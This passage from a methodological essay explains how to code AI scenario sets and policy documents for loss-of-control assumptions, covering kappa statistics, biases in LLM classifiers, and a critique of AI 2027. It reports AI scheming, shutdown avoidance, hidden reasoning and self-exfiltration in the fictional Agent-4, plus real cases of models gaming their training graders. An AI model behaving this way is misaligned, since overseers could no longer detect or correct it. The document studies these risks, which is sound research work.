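But a kappa that depends on so few documents is also unstable. If Reader B changed one answer to "yes" to match Reader A's, kappa would rise from 0.54 to 0.64. The same thing happens in real studies. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to imagined policy risks, two people classified 100 randomly chosen responses, and each found only about a dozen of the kind they were looking for. Their kappa was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.96.

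Some researchers think kappa is too severe in such cases. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how people interrupt AI agents, two coders agreed on 91% of incidents in a first screening and had a kappa of 0.47. Most of the incidents fell into one category, "no stop", and the study recommends reading kappa together with raw agreement. Another option is AC1, a statistic that assumes much less chance agreement when one answer dominates. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and AI judge literary style, AC1 was 0.90 for one category where kappa was 0.62. AC1 would be about 0.93 for the 100 documents in the example.

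The result here is either 0.54 or 0.93, depending on the formula, so reviewers shouldn't report one figure alone. They can avoid most of the argument over formulas by publishing the four counts (here 4, 3, 3 and 90), from which anyone can calculate either figure.

They can also add more of the rare cases. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) looked for strong claims about identity in posts by AI agents. Such claims made up 5.7% of the collection, so a random 100 posts would have contained about six. The researchers therefore filled half of their test sample with them. Their two coders, both language models, reached a kappa of only 0.37, which a handful of cases could hardly have established. The research service could likewise give its readers extra documents that probably include loss of control, as long as it leaves these out when it estimates how common loss of control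 is.

### Where readers disagree

Readers usually agree more about what a text contains than about how to judge it as a whole. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities' rules on generative AI, two coders agreed 88% of the time about disclosure (kappa 0.82). They agreed only 57% of the time (kappa 0.40) when sorting 75 cases into five categories, from permitted to clearly prohibited, and 21 of their 32 disagreements were at just two of the boundaries between categories.

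For scenario sets, the hardest grades to tell apart will probably be 4 and 5, where a reader has to decide whether a failure of control changed the outcome, so most of the codebook's examples should cover that boundary. Axes should be easier to code, because authors generally name them. For the grades, reviewers can use weighted kappa, which penalizes confusing 4 with 5 less than confusing 1 with 5. If more than two people read the documents, they can use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement in a similar way.

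Kappa also makes it easier to compare entries that have different numbers of possible answers. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a review of software engineering research, two people agreed on about 66% of papers when they had 22 categories to choose from and about 86% when they had three. The kappas were much closer, 0.62 and 0.68, because people are less likely to agree by chance with 22 categories.

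After calculating their agreement, the readers have to settle the disputed cases. Three coders for *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) discussed each dispute and gave the more cautious answer wherever they still disagreed. For the controllability premise, the cautious answer is "unclear", since a reader who wrongly answers "found" accuses authors of an oversight they may not have made. The coders of the Australian rules kept the original classifications and recorded every disagreement. Publishing the answers from before and after the discussion would combine the advantages of both approaches.

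Readers can agree closely and still be wrong. Two colleagues who have worked together on AI safety for years may both see complacency in a sentence that an economist would find innocent. It helps if the second reader doubts that loss of control is a serious danger.

### What existing reviews have counted

No published review appears to have coded a collection of AI scenario sets for loss of control, and no one seems to have done this for national risk registers, in which governments list the emergencies they plan for. The share of either that takes for granted that AI stays controllable is therefore unknown.

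Barnett and colleagues come closest in method. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025. They started with 555 records, rejected 436 based on their titles and abstracts, read the other 119 in full and kept 59. Twenty-one of the 59 were mainly about AI, and 20 of those were published in 2022 or later.

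Their kappa of 0.94 measures agreement on which papers to include. Two authors screened abstracts in rounds of 50 until they agreed well enough, which took about 200 abstracts, and one author then screened the remaining 355 alone. They report no kappa for their classification of what the papers contain.

They also did not code for control, that is, whether people could still correct the technology. Their variables included the kind of technology, who wrote and who judged the scenarios, the scenarios' content and medium, the purpose of the work, and how far participants shaped it. Ten of the 59 papers used scenarios mainly to anticipate threats, and four of those, all from 2024, were about AI, so a second team could start there. That team would still be reading academic papers from one library, with hardly any of the government and consultancy scenarios that planners use.

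Other work is closer in subject but has a different purpose. Stix and colleagues collected scenarios that include loss of control but didn't count the documents that omit it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) surveys scenarios about human-level AI and distinguishes them by how suddenly progress arrives, rather than by whether people stay in charge. The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* compares how 20 member countries assess national risks, and the OECD has also rated how well Israel, Ireland, Korea and the United States can manage emerging risks. Both cover governments' practices and capacities, and a government could do well on them with no entry for AI in its risk register.

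Researchers have done much more of this work on governance documents. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify more than 950 laws, standards and similar texts by the risks they cover. Some of the team had built the MIT AI Risk Repository, and others work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which keeps the archive of texts. In April 2026, CSET published an update under the same title that covers more than 1,000 texts.

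According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the risks covered by the most documents are security weaknesses, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. Those covered by the fewest are AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm. The category closest to loss of control, AI that pursues goals in conflict with human goals or values, is in neither group. Most of the documents come from the US federal government, so the ranking may be quite different elsewhere.

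A smaller comparison, posted on a forum in 2026, scored 21 governance instruments against 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 meant the instrument did not mention the risk, 1 that it only mentioned it, 2 that it contained provisions on it, and 3 that it also had means of enforcing them. The average score was 0.64. Alignment and control scored highest of the eight broad categories, but averaged only 1.04, barely more than a mention.

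That first place needs some care, partly because the 21 instruments included the safety policies of AI companies, which exist largely to deal with alignment and control. Two of these policies scored 2.3, compared with 1.3 for the European Union's AI Act. The monitoring of deceptive AI, which one might expect to find under alignment, scored close to zero across all 21 instruments. One person did the scoring, so there is no measure of agreement between scorers, although the author published the excerpts and the reasoning behind the scores.

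### Why laws and policies are not scenarios

These results can't substitute for the missing review, and they don't show that governments think about control more than about most other risks, because a law only tells people what to do. Legislators may require every AI system to have an off switch because they fear that they will need one, or because they copied the clause from another country. Neither reason shows whether they expect the switch to work. A scenario describes what happens when somebody tries to use the switch, including whether it works.

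Two of the four signs don't carry over to laws. A law doesn't describe alternative futures, so it has no axes along which control could vary or stay fixed. Blame is even more misleading. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions target what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. In a scenario set, that would be some evidence that the writers had thought mainly about misuse, but it is normal in a law because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of people and organisations. Even legislators who are very worried about rogue AI will write laws that tell companies what to do.

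A government can also address the risk of losing control of AI in one kind of document and overlook it in another. Its parliament may pass strict rules on this risk in the same month that its labour ministry publishes four scenarios in which every AI system stays under human control. A reviewer who had read only the law would wrongly assume that the ministry's planners had considered the risk.

National strategies are a borderline case because some contain a chapter on possible futures. The research service could include that chapter and leave out the rest, provided it applies the same rule to every country.

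### Classification by language models

Mylius and colleagues used a language model because few teams have enough people to read 1,000 documents twice. According to CSET, they first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test on six documents gives a fair idea of how a model handles common risks, but not rare ones. If 4% of all documents cover a risk, the chance that none of the six does is 0.96⁶, or about 78%.

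The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the model tended to over-attribute coverage when a document contained language related to governance. An earlier version of the Initiative's *AI Governance Map* rejected one of its own results for a similar reason. "Governance failure" had come out as one of the most widely covered risks, but the researchers decided that the model did not understand the category well enough for the finding to be usable. Nearly every law is about governance, and the model may have counted that as discussion of governance failing.

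A model reviewing scenario sets could count a bland promise of "robust guardrails" as coverage of loss of control. This error would make authors look more careful than they were.

Even a small tendency of this sort badly distorts the count when the category is rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 scenario sets include a failure of control. A model finds nine of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190, which is 19. It classifies 180 of the 200 sets correctly, or 90%, but only nine of its 28 flags are correct. The research service would report that 14% of governments' scenario sets include a failure of control, when the true figure is 5%.

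According to a summary of *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the MIT team tried to reduce such errors in the April update by replacing a five-point scale with three answers (no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage) and rewriting the instructions to make the model less overconfident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its results as indicative and is conducting a systematic validation study.

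The choice of model also affects the results. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) compared the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other policy documents. Five models, given the same instructions and settings, scored how similar each pair was on 15 kinds of activity, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Their scores differed, most of all on methods for identifying AI-generated content.

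Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine pairs by hand. Their scores were usually close to one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. Semitsu and colleagues suggest that the models lacked detailed scoring rules and worked examples, which a good codebook would supply. They recommend that people use the system for drafts and check the results.

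Their test also left out extraction, the step that matters most for finding omissions. A single model had already extracted the relevant activities from all ten documents, and nobody measured what it missed. The researchers who scored worked from these extracts and from model-written summaries, so they may have agreed with one another more than if they had read the documents themselves.

Semitsu and colleagues also propose combining several models or letting them vote. Voting helps when the models make different mistakes, but if all of them are too generous, the result will be too. *The human-authorship halo* used models from different families so that a shared bias would be less likely to inflate agreement.

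Models can do this kind of work well. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, the model agreed with each of two people about as often as they agreed with each other, or more often, although the researchers stress that this doesn't make its labels correct. Agreement can also be high because the model has picked up one rater's habits. This may have happened in *The As-If Machine*, where one of the two human raters turned the codebook into instructions for the model. The model then had a kappa of 0.91 with that rater and 0.80 with the other, though the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance. Comparing the model with a third person who had no part in writing the instructions would be a fairer test.

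*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports on people and models that followed the same coding instructions, and it mentions evidence that models may struggle with concepts that were rare or absent in their training data. Passive loss of control could be one of these concepts, because stories about it often lack the familiar vocabulary of rogue AI. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes than those in the MIT pilot or the Japanese study, but the research service would have to show this on scenario sets with enough cases of passive loss of control.

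The service could sensibly have a model copy out every passage that might bear on control, use software to check that each quotation appears in the document, and leave the grading to people. If the model also decides which documents people should read, the service has to check for misses as well as false alarms. People would quickly find the 19 false alarms by reading the 28 flagged sets. The one missed set would be among the other 172, and a random sample of 30 of those would have only about a one-in-six chance of including it.

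## The same reading applied to documents that expect loss of control

A fair reader should also notice when authors take for granted that AI will escape control. If the method is used only to criticize authors who assume AI will stay controllable, people who worry about AI will like the results, but others will have little reason to trust them.

The opposite of the controllability premise, here called the escape premise, is that AI systems will not act as intended and that people will either fail to notice or fail to correct them. Authors can vary this premise, argue for it, declare it or leave it unstated, as they can with controllability.

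### Assumptions in 81 academic papers

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, for such assumptions. In September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined AI with phrases such as "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts, and dropped 29 of those on closer reading, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a coding sheet to record how it defined AI, how it treated time and probability, and which material and social conditions it considered.

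Many of the papers treat AI as humanity's rival. They compare it with people in games and tests, then infer general ability from a few scores. According to Bareis and colleagues, even the names of the tests imply a contest. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, was originally going to be called Humanity's Last Stand.

A "considerable proportion" of the papers tie loss of control to consciousness, sentience or something similar. One defines intelligent machines as sentient, and another stipulates that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Such papers tend to assume that a mind will emerge once the algorithms perform well enough, a claim that philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed for decades.

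Other papers attach probabilities or dates to their predictions. One puts a 5% probability on human-level AI arriving within a few years and assumes that it would threaten humanity's existence from the start. Another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make the predictions seem more precise than is justified. In a further group of papers, AI escapes control by suddenly improving itself, and it is unclear what warning signs to look for.

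Most strikingly, almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. In most of them, AI simply becomes more capable. One exception is by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and diminishing returns will slow progress. Such limits must take effect eventually, but AI has improved so quickly since 2024 that they evidently haven't yet.

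Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. They would rather study how AI is embedded in society now, including who owns the infrastructure.

Bareis and colleagues give examples that show the assumptions occur, but they rarely report how often. A reader can't tell whether a "considerable proportion" means 15 papers or 50. Their conclusion also goes further than the evidence, because a claim can be true even if the arguments for it in all 81 papers are bad. And the sample may not contain the best arguments. Bareis and colleagues mention an earlier finding that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but their search excluded any that the databases didn't list.

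### Loss of control without consciousness

Researchers who take loss of control seriously can answer the complaint about consciousness by pointing out that their argument doesn't depend on it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, tells readers who doubt that AI understands anything to read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands". A system that copies itself to an outside server does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. The international survey by Bengio and colleagues lists three conditions for active loss of control (capability, propensity and opportunity), and consciousness isn't one of them.

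They can also cite observed behaviour. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* cites OpenAI researchers who found that models were cheating the system that graded them in training. The researchers caught the cheating partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. That finding, like METR's list of agents that acted against their users' intentions, appeared after Bareis and colleagues had finished their search.

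*AI 2027* also supplies much of what the 81 papers lack. In the story, China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI in mid-2026 and depends partly on smuggled chips. By the end of that year, AI uses 2.5% of America's electricity capacity. Later, 300,000 copies of an AI system, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, speed up research only about 50-fold, because there aren't enough computers to run all their experiments. The numbers are open to doubt, but the scenario plainly takes material limits into account.

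This answer is weaker on probability. Cheating in training shows that AI systems can act against their developers' intentions, but it doesn't show how likely they are to end up beyond anyone's control.

### The four signs in reverse

Each sign of the controllability premise has a mirror image, which can count as evidence of the escape premise.

| Sign | Found if | Not found if |
|---|---|---|
| Description of AI | AI appears only as an agent pursuing goals of its own | AI does at least one job as people intended |
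| Blame for harm | AI causes every harm, against people's wishes | People cause at least one harm with AI that obeys them |
| Choice of uncertainties | Scenarios differ only in how fast AI improves and how well alignment works | They also differ in what people do about a misaligned system |
| Omissions | No oversight, correction or institutional response ever works | At least one such response changes the outcome |

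The entry on uncertainties refers to scenario sets that vary only alignment and speed. In such a set, people are safe only when the AI is aligned, because no scenario includes a misaligned system that somebody catches and switches off. The set can still look open-minded because it varies alignment.

These signs also have innocent explanations. A paper commissioned to study rogue AI, for example, will naturally focus on it. That explanation is weaker for a forecast, which is meant to describe what will probably happen.

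### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is such a forecast. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, as it builds increasingly capable AI systems. By September 2027 the latest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and is secretly planning to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. Monitoring turns up what the AI Futures Project describes as "speculative but frightening" evidence, and a whistleblower gives it to the press. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to slow down with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

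In the "race" ending they carry on, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending they vote 6–4 to reassess. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, and contradictions between the copies' answers expose what it has been hiding. They shut it down and build systems whose reasoning people can read.

The table records evidence for and against each mirror-image sign.

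| Sign | Evidence for | Evidence against | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of AI | Agent-4 schemes to gain influence and avoid shutdown | Agent-1 resembles a "scatterbrained employee", and Agent-2 is mostly aligned | No |
| Blame for harm | AI kills almost everyone in one ending | Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and some of OpenBrain's leaders dream of seizing power with obedient AI | No |
| Choice of uncertainties | Both endings begin with the same misaligned system and rapid progress | The endings divide over a decision by people | No |
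| Omissions | Nobody stops the AI in the race ending | Researchers expose and shut down Agent-4 in the slowdown ending | No |

None of the signs is present, but the table doesn't show how the three claims fare separately. Agent-4 and China's most advanced system both fail to act as intended in both endings. People notice the problem with Agent-4 before the endings divide, so of the three claims, only the one about correction differs between them. In both endings, the usual training fails to produce a superhuman AI that does what its developers wanted.

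AI 2027 argues for this constant rather than leaving it as an unstated assumption. In its account, training rewards Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at difficult tasks. The developers can reward honesty only where they can check it, so elsewhere the system learns to appear honest. The authors say they are very uncertain about which goals AI systems will develop, and that the literature has reached no consensus.

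AI 2027 also identifies an assumption that would change its story if it failed. From spring 2027, OpenBrain's systems think in an internal code that people cannot read. If real systems still reasoned in mostly faithful English at that stage, misalignment would be much easier to notice, and AI 2027 says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In Dewar's terms this assumption is load-bearing, and readers know what to watch for.

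In *50*, the fiftieth episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked co-author Eli Lifland how the team had decided that the AI would be misaligned. Lifland said it was probably just "the median view of our team going in". The team had built numerical models of when advanced AI would arrive and how quickly it would then improve, but had no comparable model for alignment. Lifland would like to see one but expects it to be very hard to make. So the team explains at length how AI might become misaligned, but gives little reason to think it probable.

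Lifland is also less sure that humans would be killed than the race ending may suggest. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill everyone at under 50%, since keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the story.

Most of the public argument has been about the date. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland told Filan that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median from 2028 to 2030. Newspapers reported such changes so badly that the group, the AI Futures Project, published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By mid-2026 the group's timelines had become slightly shorter again,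 according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). All of these revisions are about speed, and the team had no model of alignment that it could update in the same way.

The AI Futures Project says that neither ending is a recommendation, so there is little advice in them to which the negation test can be applied. The test is better suited to the group's later proposal, made in July 2026, to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. If AI systems reliably did what their developers intended, one of the main reasons for the delay would disappear. But the group also describes how a handful of executives or officials could use obedient superintelligence to take over a country. That danger would remain, and more time might help to prevent it, so the proposal depends only partly on the escape premise.

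### Do readers find what they expect?

A critic could say that this kind of reading only returns the reader's own opinions, and *AI 2027* gives the charge some support. A reader using Bareis and colleagues' checklist would probably object that the scenario portrays AI as acting autonomously and improving at an accelerating rate. The reviewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that considers superhuman AI extremely dangerous, had nearly the opposite complaint, finding the scenario too complacent even though AI kills almost everyone in its race ending. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls that ending "the only realistic path presented" and says the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". The *AI 2027* authors partly agree, acknowledging that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment.

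The categories that Bareis and colleagues use are open to a similar suspicion. The researchers criticise papers for false precision if they calculate when AI will escape control, and for creating a sense of threat if they describe the escape as sudden and unpredictable. An author who expects loss of control will find it hard to avoid both criticisms, although Bareis and colleagues approve of careful descriptions that acknowledge their limits.

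Readers should write the rules before they start reading. The rules have to define what would count as not finding a sign, and some real document has to be able to meet that definition. The British government's 2026 scenarios show that a document can pass both lists of signs. Rogue systems cause outages in Open Frontier, while in Augmented Growth people learn from dangerous incidents and make AI safer.

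**The review should use readers with opposed views.** Suppose that 20 of 100 documents rest on the escape premise. A reader who thinks the danger is overblown finds 18 of them but wrongly flags 24 of the other 80, so fewer than half of that reader's 42 flags are correct. A reader who fears loss of control finds only 12 and wrongly flags four. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both flag about 11 of the real cases and one of the others. Nearly all their shared verdicts will be right, but they will disagree about or both miss many of the real cases, so the disputed documents should count as "unclear". Agreement statistics measure only how often the readers agree, so the review should also report which way each reader leans.

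A reader who disagrees with a document can also catch plain mistakes in it. Bareis and colleagues write that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But Andreessen, whom they call an accelerationist, has publicly dismissed fears of existential risk. A colleague who shared those fears would probably have questioned the sentence.

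Both lists apply to every text, including those that criticise other people's assumptions. If AI systems started to escape control within a few years, Bareis and colleagues' advice to study who owns AI and what it depends on would still be useful, and might even help people regain control. But their advice to pay less attention to the most extreme outcomes would lose its support. They defend that advice mainly by finding fault with other people's arguments, whereas "AI as Normal Technology" gives reasons to expect that control will hold.

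Reviewers should record the passages that count against their verdict, and they can also ask a document's authors which ones the review missed. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, offers money for criticism. According to its *About Us* page, it pays $100 for an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Critics found faults in the timelines model, and the team changed it. But Lifland told Filan that the alternative scenarios were less exciting than the team had hoped.

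These precautions don't remove every fault. Experienced readers will recognize *AI 2027*, and most will already have an opinion of it. Readers with opposing views can also share a blind spot. They may argue at length about whether Agent-4 is plausible without noticing an office that has stopped checking its software.

The mirror-image list has its own bias, because it was made by reversing a list meant to catch complacency. Someone who started from the sceptics' concerns might also have listed a failure to explain where the chips, electricity and money will come from, which has no counterpart in the original list. *AI 2027* would pass that check, unlike nearly all of the 81 papers.
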